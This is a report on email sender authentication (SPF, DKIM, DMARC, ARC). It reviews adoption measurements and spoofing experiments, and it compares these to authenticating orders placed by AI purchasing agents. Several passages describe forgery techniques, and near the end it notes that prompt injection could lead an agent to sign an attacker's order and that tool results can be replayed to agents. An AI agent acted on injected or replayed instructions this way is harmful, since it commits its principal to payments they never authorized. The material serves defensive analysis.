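All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells the system, and they illustrate the design with a scenario instead of testing it in use. The design's protection against unauthorized payments depends on a payment system that rejects payments without the single-use credential. Borea would still need a reason to believe that the authority record came from Acme. A vLEI could help by identifying a director who signs the first entry.

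Acme might not want to show Borea its spending rules. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Acme's agent could prove that the order satisfied a policy without disclosing the highest price Acme would pay. The paper's prototype covers only part of its model and doesn't yet tie the proof to the context of the request. Borea would also need to know that the policy was Acme's.

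## How many domains adopted email sender authentication, and how strictly

A domain name is the easiest evidence for Northgate to offer Borea, and this kind of evidence has been tested longest in email. Domain owners have been able to list their authorized mail servers since 2003, and other mechanisms followed. Because the records are public, researchers can measure how many owners use them and how strictly.

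### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

An email has two sender addresses. The sending server gives the envelope address to the receiving server during delivery, and error messages go back to that address. The recipient sees the other address in the "From" line. The two can differ for good reasons, such as when a mailing company sends a client's newsletter.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) covers the envelope address. The domain's owner publishes a DNS record listing the IP addresses that may send its mail. Acme's might look like this:

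```
v=spf1 ip4:198.51.100.0/28 include:mailhost.example -all
```

The record authorizes 16 of Acme's own addresses and every address that mailhost.example's record authorizes. The ending "-all" means that mail from any other address fails. The receiving server looks up the record for the envelope domain and checks whether the connecting server's address is on the list.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature that covers the message's body and some of its headers, including the From line. A header names the signing domain and a "selector", which tells the receiver which of that domain's public keys to fetch from the DNS. DKIM usually survives simple forwarding, while SPF usually fails because the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list. But when a message arrives without a signature, the receiver can't tell whether the domain never signs its mail or a forger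 sent the message. Web Bot Auth has the same limitation.

Neither SPF nor DKIM requires the domain it checks to match the one in the From line, so a forger can pass both using their own domain. DMARC adds this requirement, called alignment. A message passes DMARC if either SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the one in the From line. Under the usual "relaxed" rule, news.acme.example matches acme.example because both belong to the same organization. The "strict" rule requires identical names.

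The owner also publishes a DMARC record stating how it would like receivers to handle mail that fails:

- "None" expresses no preference.
- "Quarantine" means that the owner considers the message suspicious, and receivers usually put it in the spam folder.
- "Reject" means that the owner considers the use of its name invalid.

The last two are enforcement policies. The owner can also ask receivers for reports on mail that uses its domain. An owner that publishes "none" and collects these reports is only monitoring.

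### A forged message from Dana

Suppose a forger posing as Dana emails Borea's sales desk to have Acme's license keys sent to a new address. The forger owns bulkpost.example and has set up SPF and DKIM for it correctly.

```
Connecting server:  203.0.113.7
Envelope sender:    bounce@bulkpost.example
DKIM signature:     d=bulkpost.example
From:               Dana <dana@acme.example>
```

| Test | What Borea's mail server compares | Result |
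|---|---|---|
| SPF | 203.0.113.7 with the list for bulkpost.example | Pass |
| DKIM | The signature with the public key of bulkpost.example | Pass |
| DMARC alignment | bulkpost.example with acme.example | Fail |

What happens next depends on Acme's policy and Borea's own rules. If Acme's policy is "reject", many mail servers would refuse the message. If it is "none", the failure has no effect, and the message goes through Borea's ordinary spam filter. If Acme has no DMARC record, the third test doesn't apply.

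Mail from a mailing company that Acme had hired would fail in the same way if the company used only its own domain in the envelope and the signature. RFC 9989, the IETF's current DMARC standard, says there is no generally accepted way for a domain owner to list outside domains that may sign for it. Acme can instead publish a key for the mailing company under Acme's own domain. DMARC then passes, but the result identifies only Acme, so it doesn't show the recipient that another company sent the message on Acme's behalf.

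DMARC also validates only the domain, not the part of the address before the @ sign, according to the IETF. Borea would learn from a pass that Acme had authorized the use of acme.example in the message, but not that Dana wrote it. A thief with Dana's password could have sent it, and so could a colleague if Acme's mail server lets employees use each other's addresses.

DMARC also doesn't stop a forger who registers acme-purchasing.example and sets up all three mechanisms there, or one who uses "Dana, Acme Purchasing" as the display name for an unrelated address. The IETF leaves both outside the protocol's scope.

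### Adoption in narrow and broad samples

Anyone can count SPF and DMARC records by looking up each domain on a list in DNS. DKIM is harder to count because a scanner needs each domain's selector, which appears only in the headers of mail from that domain.

Hu and Wang (2018), in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, checked the million most popular domains as ranked by the web-traffic company Alexa. In October 2017, 4.6% had a valid DMARC record, and only about 1% had an enforcement policy.

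Later studies used other lists. In *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, written for the European Commission, Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022) tried to cover every domain name they could find, popular or not. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025; first presented in 2023) merged five monthly editions of Tranco, a website popularity ranking designed for research. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues) followed only Tranco's top 100,000.

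Two more recent counts come from industry. EasyDMARC (2026), which sells DMARC services, announced results for 1.8 million domains. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* reports on a daily scan of Tranco's top million domains that Berezin runs at a marketing company.

| Study | Sample | Date of data | SPF | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Wang | Alexa top 1 million | October 2017 | 45.0% | 4.6% |
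| Bayer and colleagues | About 247 million names | Second quarter of 2021 | 31.4% | 3.3% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Tranco top 1 million | May 2023 | 60.2% | 22.6% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 12.8 million from Tranco | January–May 2023 | 56.5% | 13.6% |
| Länge and colleagues | Tranco top 100,000 | April 2025 | – | 55.6% |
| Länge and colleagues | The same domains | December 2025 | – | 58.4% |
| EasyDMARC | "Top" 1.8 million | Early 2026 | – | 52.1% |
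| Berezin | Tranco top 1 million | July 2026 | About 62% | About 46% |

The table shows strong growth, but the samples differ, and ignoring that could also make DMARC adoption seem to have fallen between 2017 and 2021. The study by Czybik and colleagues offers the safest comparison of sample sizes because it used one method for both of its samples. DMARC adoption was 22.6% in the top million domains and 13.6% overall, which implies about 13% for the less popular domains. EasyDMARC's figure doesn't fit this pattern of lower adoption in larger samples, since it is higher than Berezin's despite the larger sample. The company didn't say in its announcement which ranking it used.

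Popular domains are more likely to have staff who look after email and a name worth forging. A broad sample includes many domains whose owners never used them for email, though these can still be useful to a forger. Hu and Wang give the example of office.com, which had no mail server but would have looked convincing in a message to Microsoft's customers.

An unused domain is easy to protect because a strict policy can't block any genuine mail. Czybik and colleagues found that about half of the domains with an SPF record but no server for incoming mail had authorized nobody to send. This may also explain why the few DMARC records that Bayer and colleagues found were fairly strict, with 37% set to "reject", compared with about 12% in Hu and Wang's sample of popular domains.

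These figures count a domain that sends millions of messages the same as one that sends none, so they don't measure the share of email that DMARC protects. Borea's exposure would depend on who its customers are. According to EasyDMARC, 95% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, have a DMARC record, and more than 80% enforce it. In the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private companies, just over half of the companies only monitor.

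### How strict the records are

Länge and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, classified each record by what the owner asks receivers to do with forged mail and whether the owner asks for reports. They scanned the same 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, the valid records divided as follows:

| Treatment the owner requests for failing mail | Without reports | With reports | Total |
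|---|---|---|---|
| None, for the domain or its subdomains | 15.5% | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Quarantine or reject, but only for some messages | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| At least quarantine for all messages | 3.3% | 17.0% | 20.3% |
| Reject for all messages | 2.9% | 23.8% | 26.7% |

The first row shows that 51.2% of valid records gave recipients no protection. It includes domains with a strict main policy but a weak one for subdomains, because a forger could invent an address at a subdomain such as support.acme.example. The second row covers domains that applied their policy to only a percentage of failing messages, which the version of DMARC then in force allowed. A forger could get around this by sending more messages.

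The researchers recommend the setting at the bottom right, which applies "reject" to every message, including those from subdomains, with reports. Between April and December, the share of the 100,000 domains using this setting rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. The share with any DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, including about 0.6% with invalid records. The recommended setting therefore accounted for more than half of the net growth, but it remained uncommon even among the most popular domains.

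Over the eight months, 89.3% of domains stayed in the same category. Among those that published their first valid record, about 63% started with a setting that gave no protection, and only 12% went straight to the recommended setting.

In 185 cases, a domain also appeared to go from no record to a quarantine-level policy and back to no record. Länge and colleagues suspect that owners removed the policy because too much genuine mail had failed the checks. However, they counted a domain as having no record whenever they couldn't reach it, so some of these reversals may be failed lookups.

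Simple mistakes made about 1% of the records invalid. The most common mistakes were in the address for reports, where owners often left out the required "mailto:". Others misspelled the policy, for example as "quarantinei".

### SPF records that authorize too many senders

A strict DMARC policy can still fail to stop forged mail if the domain's SPF record authorizes too many IP addresses, because one aligned SPF pass satisfies DMARC. Czybik and colleagues reported that 34.7% of domains with SPF records in early 2023 authorized more than 100,000 IP addresses, and about a third authorized fewer than 20.

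Just under 10,000 domains authorized more than 100,000 addresses through their own entries, compared with 2.5 million that did so by including another company's record. Email providers tell their customers to include these records. Microsoft's record covered 491,520 addresses and Google's 328,960, whereas one from the French hosting company OVH covered two.

A long list is dangerous only if a stranger can send mail from an address on it. To test this, the researchers rented web space from five hosting companies for about 30 euros in total and sent themselves messages under the names of other domains that had authorized the same companies' servers. Four of the five companies allowed the messages to be sent. The researchers could obtain an SPF pass for 26,095 domains, including some belonging to banks and political parties. A forger who put one of these domains in both the envelope and the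 From line would also pass DMARC, even if the owner's policy was "reject".

The number of authorized addresses was a poor guide to the danger. One hosting company had 514 authorized addresses and exposed 713 domains, while another had 672 and exposed none. It matters more whether the company checks which customer may use which domain. Amazon's shared key for signing agents' requests raises a similar problem.

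Czybik and colleagues also found errors in 2.9% of SPF records, or 211,018 domains. The most common error was a reference to another record that the receiver couldn't find. In 36,743 cases, the domain named in the reference didn't exist. An attacker can register any of these names that is available and authorize their own servers to send mail from the victim's domain.

Some errors came from the providers. SPF allows a record to trigger at most 10 DNS lookups, to limit the work receivers do. The hosting company Bluehost recommended a record that needed 14, which affected 68,347 domains. The researchers sent 111,951 emails to warn operators about errors. Two weeks later, 3.3% of the errors were gone.

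### What the large mailbox providers required

In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending either of them 5,000 or more messages a day would have to adopt DMARC during 2024. Microsoft joined them in May 2025. According to Länge and colleagues, senders need SPF, DKIM and a valid DMARC record, but a policy of "none" is enough, though Microsoft recommends "reject". All three companies recommend reports but don't require them. Mail from senders that don't comply may go to spam or be refused.

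The number of DMARC records jumped after the 2024 rules, according to Berezin, and by July 18, 2026, 458,467 of Tranco's top million domains had one. The rules can't account for all of the growth, because surveys of the top million had already found an increase from 11.9% in 2022 to 22.6% in May 2023, before the rules were announced. Nobody has compared similar groups of domains with and without the requirement, so its exact effect is unknown.

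Publication has outrun enforcement. Only 46.9% of the domains with a record in Berezin's scan had an enforcement policy that applied to all failing mail, and the share had slipped by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days. The most common record was the shortest one that meets the requirement:

```
v=DMARC1; p=none;
```

Berezin found exactly this text at 58,064 domains, and the same text without the last semicolon at another 32,682. Together they make up about a fifth of all the records. Neither version provides for reports, so the owners aren't using them to monitor anything.

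This is a predictable result of the rule. Once SPF and DKIM work, a company that wants its newsletters to reach Gmail users can comply by adding one line to its DNS records. A stricter policy brings no further benefit under the rule, and the company would first have to find every outside service that sends mail in its name and make sure each one passes the alignment test. The IETF warns that this may take many months of reading reports. If the company misses a service, its own invoices may end up in spam. The company bears that risk, while much of the benefit of blocking forgeries goes to the people who would have received them.

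Even with a "none" policy, DMARC helps mailbox providers filter spam, because they can link a message that passes to the domain's past behavior. The policy doesn't stop forgeries of the domain.

Domain owners can also use monitoring as a first step toward enforcement, but few move on quickly. In the Karlsruhe data, 19,625 domains started with a "none" policy and reporting turned on. By December, 2,225 of them, or about 11%, had moved to quarantine or reject for all messages.

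Protection has clearly increased over a longer period. About 1% of the top million domains had an enforcement policy in October 2017, compared with about 21% in July 2026. The two figures use different rankings of domains, but not different enough to explain the gap. Policies have also become stricter. Länge and colleagues report that Tatang and colleagues found "none" in almost 75% of DMARC records in 2021, and the share is now around half. It is unclear how much of this improvement the mailbox providers caused.

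Large networks such as Cloudflare could put similar pressure on agent operators by refusing unsigned traffic. Operators would have a strong reason to sign some requests, but sites would still need to know which operators sign all their requests. A domain gives mail servers roughly this assurance about its own mail when it publishes a DMARC enforcement policy.

### What changed in RFC 9989

In May 2026, the IETF published RFC 9989, which put DMARC on its standards track. The RFC replaced a 2015 specification that had not come out of the IETF's own standards process. DMARC records still begin with "DMARC1", so domain owners don't have to replace their existing ones.

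| Subject | 2015 specification | RFC 9989 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual introduction | Owners could apply a policy to a percentage of failing mail | Owners can only mark the whole policy as a test |
| Which names belong together | Receivers consulted an outside list of endings, such as .co.uk, under which the public can register names | Receivers look for DMARC records at successive levels of the name, up to a fixed number of lookups |
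| Invented subdomains | The general subdomain policy applied | Owners can set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist |

The IETF dropped the percentages because receivers had rarely applied them accurately, except for 0 and 100.

The new advice about "reject" is more important for ordinary companies. Suppose Dana posts to an industry mailing list. The list's server forwards the message to every subscriber and leaves Dana's address in the From line. SPF no longer gives an aligned pass, because the message comes from the list's server. If the list has added a footer, the DKIM signature fails too. If Acme's policy is "reject", some subscribers' mail servers refuse the message. The list's software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as dead and remove them.

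RFC 9989 therefore advises against "reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. A domain owner that still wants to use "reject" should first try "none" for at least a month, then "quarantine" for an equally long time, and must sign its mail with DKIM. Receivers must not refuse a message solely because the owner's policy is "reject". If they have no other evidence, they must treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine".

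This advice conflicts with Länge and colleagues' recommendation that every owner aim for "reject". Acme, whose employees write to all sorts of people, might reasonably stop at "quarantine". The share of domains with the Karlsruhe setting, 14.8%, therefore understates how many owners chose sensibly. In April 2025, the owners of about 26% of the 100,000 domains asked for at least "quarantine" on all failing mail.

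The IETF doubts that its advice will change much, since few receivers make allowances for mailing lists. The lists have adapted by putting their own address in the From line. The message then passes DMARC under the list's domain, but the recipient's server no longer has authenticated evidence that it came from Acme. If an agent platform re-signed every request in its own name and dropped the earlier signatures, Borea would likewise have no authenticated evidence that a request came from Acme.

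## Experiments that forged email past sender authentication

DNS records show what domain owners ask for, but not whether a message forged in Dana's name would reach Borea's inbox. Researchers have tested this by sending forgeries to their own accounts at real mail providers. Hu and Wang (2018), in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, sent plain forgeries and then tested whether warnings help recipients. Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020), in *Composition Kills*, wrote messages that different programs would read differently. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*, looked for weaknesses at every stage from sending to display. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023), in *Forward Pass*, concentrated on forwarding.

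| Study | What the researchers tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Wang | 35 mail providers and 488 people | 34 providers put at least one forgery in the inbox |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 providers and 19 mail programs or web interfaces, with 18 types of attack | All were vulnerable to some attacks |
| Shen and colleagues | 30 mail services and 23 mail programs, with 14 types of attack | All were vulnerable to some attacks |
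| Liu and colleagues | 16 providers and 4 mailing-list services | Four classes of attack through forwarding worked |

Providers have since fixed many of these flaws, so the results describe mail systems as they were when tested. The causes are more lasting, and most could also affect signed requests from agents.

### Receivers that ignore the sender's policy

Hu and Wang forged addresses at 30 real domains. Ten had no authentication records, ten had SPF or DKIM with a policy of "none", and ten had a policy of "reject". The researchers varied the content from a blank message to a real phishing email, used both a fixed and a changing IP address, and repeated every combination five times. Each provider received 1,500 forgeries, ten minutes apart, between December 2017 and January 2018.

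Only Hotmail blocked everything, and even Hotmail delivered a forgery, with a warning, when the false sender was in the recipient's contacts. But a provider needed to let through only one message in 1,500 to count among the 34. The share of forgeries that reached the inbox is more informative. Averaging the results for individual providers gives roughly these rates:

| What the provider checked | Providers | Domain without records | Policy of "none" | Policy of "reject" |
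|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | 16 | 60% | 45% | 13% |
| SPF, and usually DKIM, but not DMARC | 15 | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Nothing | 4 | 94% | 95% | 94% |

Providers that checked DMARC delivered 39.0% of all forgeries, and those that checked only SPF or DKIM delivered 39.3%. Hu and Wang concluded that checking DMARC had a relatively minor effect. The last column suggests that DMARC can be more effective than these averages imply. Two-thirds of the forgeries used domains whose owners hadn't asked receivers to block anything, so DMARC could make little difference to them. Where the owner had asked for rejection, ten of the 16 providers that checked DMARC delivered no forgeries. The other six apparently didn't treat the policy as binding, and one of them, Fastmail, delivered 64% of these forgeries.

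Providers had reason to be lenient, because users leave a mail service that loses genuine messages. According to Google figures quoted by Hu and Wang, 92% of the mail arriving at Gmail in 2015 had SPF, but only 26.1% came with a DMARC policy. A provider that rejected everything it couldn't verify would have lost a lot of real mail.

Most of these flaws were gone within about two years. When Shen and colleagues repeated the test on their 30 services, 23 rejected mail that failed SPF or DMARC, and the other seven sent it to the spam folder. This doesn't protect a domain without SPF or DMARC records, because the services have nothing to check mail in its name against. RFC 9989 also now officially allows some of this leniency.

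Borea would have even less guidance when dealing with agents, because Web Bot Auth has no equivalent of a "reject" policy. A website might also find a signature invalid and serve the request anyway to avoid losing a customer. That risk is an inference from email, as none of the four studies tested agents.

### Components that read the same message differently

Chen and colleagues attempted a harder kind of forgery. They assumed that the impersonated domain had configured everything correctly and that the receiving provider rejected mail that failed DMARC, so a forged message had to pass the checks. They looked for messages that two programs would interpret differently, since a message may go through six or more components before anyone reads it.

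At six of the ten providers, programs inside the mail server interpreted messages differently. In Gmail, the program that checked signatures and the program that looked up keys could read the same domain name differently, so Gmail fetched the attacker's key and reported that facebook.com had signed the message. Google fixed this immediately after the researchers reported it.

All ten providers were vulnerable to disagreements between the server and the program that displays the mail. The simplest case involves a message with two From lines, although the email standard permits only one:

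1. The forger puts an address at their own domain in the first From line and Dana's address in the second.
2. The receiving server accepts the message instead of rejecting it as malformed.
3. The server runs DMARC on the first line. The forger has set up the domain properly, so the message passes.
4. The mail program displays the second line, and the reader sees a message from Dana.

When a message has several From lines, the server and the mail program can each correctly handle a different one. At iCloud, the server used the first From line and the web page showed the last. Of the 29 servers and mail programs that Chen and colleagues examined, 19 accepted such messages. Shen and colleagues demonstrated the same mismatch at iCloud and report that Apple fixed the problems they found.

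Rejecting every malformed message would also block genuine mail. Mail.ru, a Russian provider, told Chen and colleagues that it couldn't yet block ambiguous addresses because too many genuine messages had unusual headers. Repairing malformed messages can also cause problems. When Fastmail's server removed a stray space from one header line, the mail program displayed a line it would otherwise have ignored. A better approach is for the server to pass the address it verified to the mail program, so that the program doesn't have to work out the sender again.

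Borea could have this problem if a filter checks each order before the ordering service reads it. Suppose the purchasing agent signs an order with two quantities, 40 and 400. The filter might compare the first with the agent's limit while the ordering service ships the second. The signature would be valid because it covers both. SeatGeek's difficulties with Web Bot Auth show that programs can interpret a signed request differently, but the errors there made genuine signatures fail. The more dangerous possibility, that a bad order passes, is only an inference. Borea can guard against it by refusing orders with repeated fields and giving the ordering service only the values that the filter checked.

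### Shared servers that authenticate the wrong customer

SPF authorizes servers but doesn't distinguish between the customers who share them, so Czybik and colleagues were able to forge mail from other customers' domains. All 16 providers that Liu and colleagues studied shared servers among customers. Acme therefore depends on its provider to stop customers from using each other's domain names.

Chen and colleagues tested eight email providers using ordinary accounts. At seven of them, an account holder could send mail that appeared to come from another user and carried the provider's valid signature.

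Liu and colleagues found that some providers checked the sender address on mail their customers wrote, but not on outside mail that customers had set to forward. A forger could therefore send a message in a victim's name to the forger's own account at such a provider and have it forwarded to the final recipient. The message arrived from a server on the victim's SPF list, and its envelope address matched the From line, so it passed DMARC even if the victim's policy was "reject".

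The attack worked at six providers, including Microsoft's Outlook. More than 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains were vulnerable, as were 32% of US government (.gov) domains, including the State Department's. The researchers confirmed the attack by sending harmless messages to their own accounts.

Customers of Amazon's browser for agents share one signing key, so the agent case is partly documented. If Borea gave special treatment to everything with that signature, it would repeat the mistake in the SPF records. No published test has shown one customer using the key to pass as another, so the attack is still an inference. Amazon plans separate keys, but they would help only if Amazon checked which customer was using each one.

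### Forwarders that add credibility to a forgery

Forwarding often breaks SPF on genuine mail, so Gmail, Outlook and Mail.ru relaxed their checks on mail that came through certain well-known providers. They apparently assumed that those providers would have stopped any forgeries. But ten of the 16 providers that Liu and colleagues studied let users forward mail to any address without the recipient's agreement. A forgery forwarded through Outlook could reach a Gmail inbox without a warning, even if it would have gone to spam when sent directly.

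Shen and colleagues also found that Alibaba Cloud, Office 365 and Yahoo added their own DKIM signatures to forwarded mail without checking it properly first. The service would therefore put a genuine signature on an unsigned message forged in the name of another of its users. Alibaba pointed out that the DKIM standard recommends signing forwarded mail. The researchers replied, in effect, that a forwarder shouldn't sign a message that has never passed DKIM.

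Mailing lists had a related problem. Suppose a university runs a list under its own domain with a DMARC policy of "none", and a forger writes to the list in a professor's name. The message fails DMARC, but the policy lets it through. The list's server then sends it to every member from the university's machines, so it now passes. About 10% of .edu domains and 5% of .gov domains had a configuration that might allow this. Someone had already used the method for phishing at the researchers' institution, which partly prompted the study.

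The providers' responses varied, according to Liu and colleagues:

| Response at the time of publication | Providers |
|---|---|
| Fixed the reported problems | Gmail, Zoho, Hushmail, Freemail |
| Fixed them partly | Microsoft, iCloud |
| Promised to start enforcing DMARC | Gaggle |
| Tried spam filters but remained vulnerable | Mail2World |
| Did not regard them as vulnerabilities | Runbox |

This unevenness has an economic explanation. A careless forwarder mostly endangers people who use other mail services, and those people can't make it change.

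An agent platform could do similar harm by accepting a request after a weak check and signing it in its own name. If Borea relaxes its controls because it knows the platform, it relies on the platform's check, which it never sees. The splicing attack on OAuth token exchange follows this pattern, but nobody has demonstrated it on a running system, so this risk is also inferred.

### Replaying a message that Google had signed

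A DKIM signature doesn't cover the envelope address that servers deliver a message to, so anyone who receives a signed message can resend it to other people with the signature intact. Chuang, Crocker and colleagues described this problem in *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (2023), an Internet-Draft that expired in October of that year.

Chen and colleagues had shown that an attacker could sometimes alter the message as well. American Airlines, for example, signed the From line but not the subject, so an attacker could write a new subject. An attacker could sometimes also add a second From line for the mail program to display. A sender can prevent this by signing the absence of a second From line, but only Yahoo among the ten providers did so.

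In April 2025, attackers used replay against Google's users without changing anything that Google had signed. Companies that sell email security wrote most of the detailed accounts, including EasyDMARC's *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack* (2025) and Slavin, in *Phishers abuse Google sites and DKIM replay to send fake emails*. They agree on the essentials:

1. The attacker opened a Google account and registered an app that could request access to it. The app's name contained the text of the phishing message, a false notice about a subpoena.
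2. The attacker gave the app access to the attacker's own account.
3. Google's system automatically sent the attacker a security alert that included the app's name, and signed it as usual.
4. The attacker saved the alert and sent it to the victims through Outlook and another mail server, leaving the signed parts unchanged.
5. Gmail checked the signature and found it valid. The signing domain matched the From line, so the message passed DMARC although it came from a server unconnected with Google.
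6. Gmail displayed the message as signed by accounts.google.com.

One recipient was Nick Johnson, the lead developer of the Ethereum Name Service. According to Daily Security Review's *Attackers Abuse Google OAuth in Sophisticated DKIM Replay Phishing Scheme*, the message appeared in the same thread as genuine alerts from Google. Johnson noticed that its link led to sites.google.com, where Google hosts users' pages, instead of accounts.google.com.

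The signature was correct in that Google had produced exactly those words, but it did not show that Google had composed them or meant them for Johnson. Google first declined to act, then agreed to fix the flaw in its app system (Apostol, 2025, *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack and OAuth Infrastructure Flaw Exploit*). The fix would stop people from obtaining Google's signature this way, but not from replaying other signed mail.

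Of these causes, replay has the best evidence on the agent side. Lan and colleagues reused payment mandates in a simulation, and Aviv and colleagues included replay among the threats to their test system. The design of Web Bot Auth implies that an attacker could copy a signature and reuse it before it expires, but no cited experiment has tried this on a shop. Prompt injection is a likely counterpart to the trick with the app's name, since it could lead an honest agent to sign an order that an attacker wrote.

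*TRAP* (2026) tests a related problem, in which an attacker replays the results that outside tools return to an agent. Its scenarios include shop orders and bank payments. It doesn't show whether a supplier would accept a repeated signed order, but its measure of recovery would suit Borea. Under that measure, a defense succeeds only if it blocks the action caused by the replay and then lets a new, legitimate action through. The second condition matters because Borea could stop every replay by refusing all renewals, which would be no use to Acme.

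### Displays that hide the verified name

Even when the server can't verify a sender, the reader may not see a warning. Hu and Wang found that only nine of their 35 providers had any warning for forged mail, and only four showed one in their mobile apps. None of the separate mail programs they tested, such as Outlook and Apple Mail, displayed a warning. At 25 providers, a forgery in the name of a known contact appeared with that person's photo, contact card or earlier messages. Seznam, a Czech provider, marked a forged address as "trusted". Gmail added a clearer warning in 2018 and stopped showing profile photos on unverified messages in its mobile app.

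The displayed address can also mislead. Shen and colleagues found that ten services displayed addresses containing non-Latin letters that look like Latin ones, so a forger's domain could pass for paypal.com. Other addresses contained characters that the mail program dropped or displayed in a different order. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) still treats the displayed sender as a problem for mail programs, because servers may not block every forgery.

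To find out whether warnings help, Hu and Wang recruited 488 Yahoo Mail users for what looked like a survey about email habits. Ten days after the survey, they sent a phishing message in the name of Amazon Mechanical Turk, the site where they had recruited the participants. They assigned half of the participants to receive a version with a written warning. They counted clicks over the next 20 days, leaving out people whose mail settings blocked tracking.

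| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Received the phishing message | 176 | 179 |
| Opened it | 94 | 86 |
| Clicked the link | 46 | 32 |
| Clicks among those who opened it | 48.9% | 37.2% |

The difference of about 12 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.13). A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 26 points less clicking with the warning to 3 points more, so the experiment doesn't establish that the warning reduced clicking. More than a third of the people who opened the message with the warning still clicked.

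In an earlier version of their paper, Hu and Wang also report a role-playing test in which 425 people looked at screenshots and said how they would respond. In this test, the warning significantly reduced the number who chose to click for all four phishing messages. People probably pay more attention when asked to judge an email, so the realistic test is a better guide to how they behave on an ordinary working day.

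An agent's order carries a similar risk on the screen where Dana approves it. If the screen shows a name that the seller chose, Dana might see "Borea" while signing a payment to somebody else, and every later signature check would succeed. AP2's trusted surface is meant to prevent this, but these studies don't test it, so the parallel is again inferred. The click rates suggest that a warning beside the "approve" button would be a weak safeguard. The screen should show the payee's verified name, and the software should refuse a mismatch rather than leave the decision to Dana.

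### Why delivery tests don't measure how often attacks happen

The number of people deceived by forged email depends on how many forgeries attackers send, what share arrives, and how many readers act on them. Delivery tests measure only the share that arrives, and only for messages the researchers chose. Even a method that works every time may be rare in practice because attackers have easier ones, such as registering a lookalike domain and sending mail that passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC for that domain.

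The conditions also differed from those of a real campaign. Hu and Wang used mostly harmless content and sent messages slowly to limit the influence of spam filters. Liu and colleagues first exchanged legitimate mail between their domains and test accounts so that providers wouldn't treat the domains as new. A mass mailing with known malicious links would probably get through less often than these tests suggest, but a careful attacker who needs to reach only one person in Borea's accounts department might do just as well.

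Some results don't measure delivery. Shen and colleagues placed their display tests directly in the mailbox, bypassing the spam filter, to see only how mail programs showed the sender. Chen and colleagues identified combinations of servers and mail programs that disagreed, but didn't count how many people used each one. Likewise, the 12% figure is the share of popular domains that could be forged through forwarding, whether or not anyone had forged them.

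The phishing at the researchers' university and the replay of Google's alert show that attackers use some of these methods, but two incidents aren't enough to estimate how often. Researchers would need a representative sample of the mail that real accounts receive, including forgeries that the provider didn't detect.

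## Two field trials in which intermediaries vouched for traffic

Borea deals with Dana's assistant only through the third firm, which passes the order on and may vouch for what happened earlier. This arrangement has been tried on live traffic in both email and telephone networks. In email, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) let forwarders choose to add signed reports about the messages they passed on. In the telephone network, US law required phone companies to sign a statement about each caller's right to use the number shown to the recipient.

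### Why senders can't fix forwarding themselves

Forwarding can make genuine mail fail SPF and DKIM, and therefore DMARC, as when a mailing list adds a footer to Dana's message. Acme could authorize the list's server in its SPF record, but it can't do this for every forwarder, because a subscriber may forward all incoming mail to another account without telling anyone. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) describes the possible forwarders as too numerous and changeable for senders to list. Information about whether the message was genuine therefore has to come from the forwarder, which received it before the signature broke.

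### What a forwarder signs under ARC

Andersen, Long and colleagues (2019), in *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol*, define ARC as an authenticated "chain of custody" for a message. Each participating forwarder adds three headers:

| Header | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ARC-Authentication-Results | The results of the forwarder's own SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks when the message arrived |
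| ARC-Message-Signature | A signature over the message as the forwarder sent it on |
| ARC-Seal | A signature over the ARC headers, including those of earlier forwarders |

Suppose the list runs at trade.example and one subscriber works at Borea. The list's server checks Dana's message, records that it passed DMARC, adds the footer and signs the message. Borea's server finds that the message now fails DMARC for acme.example. It then checks the ARC signatures and reads the list's record that the message passed earlier.

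A valid chain proves that trade.example made this report and that nobody has changed the message since trade.example signed it. It doesn't prove that the report is true, because a dishonest server could invent a message from Dana, record a DMARC pass and sign all three headers correctly. Borea couldn't check the report against Acme's original signature, because a forwarder's changes can break that signature and ARC doesn't record what the forwarder changed. The chain also omits any forwarder that doesn't use ARC.

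ARC's supporters understood from the start that receivers would have to consider a mailing list's reputation. CircleID (2015) explained that a recipient could reasonably accept a message forwarded by a list if the ARC chain was valid, the original had passed DMARC, and the list had a good reputation. Software can test the first two conditions, but ARC left each receiver to judge the list's reputation.

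### What ten years of ARC showed

ARC began as a draft in 2015 and became an experimental specification in 2019. Adams and Levine want the IETF to end the experiment and label the specification "Historic", which would discourage new use without forcing anyone to turn ARC off.

They report that ARC worked early on inside single organizations and tightly controlled data centers. A message there may pass through several servers before delivery, and ARC let the operator check that none of them had changed it unexpectedly. The operator didn't need to investigate the signers because it controlled every server.

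A receiver had to decide which signers at other organizations to believe before letting their reports override a DMARC failure. Even the early adopters kept allow lists of forwarders whose reports they always or mostly accepted, rather than building systems that updated each signer's reputation from its behavior. The lists helped where two organizations knew each other or belonged to the same group, but this approach didn't extend to the internet as a whole.

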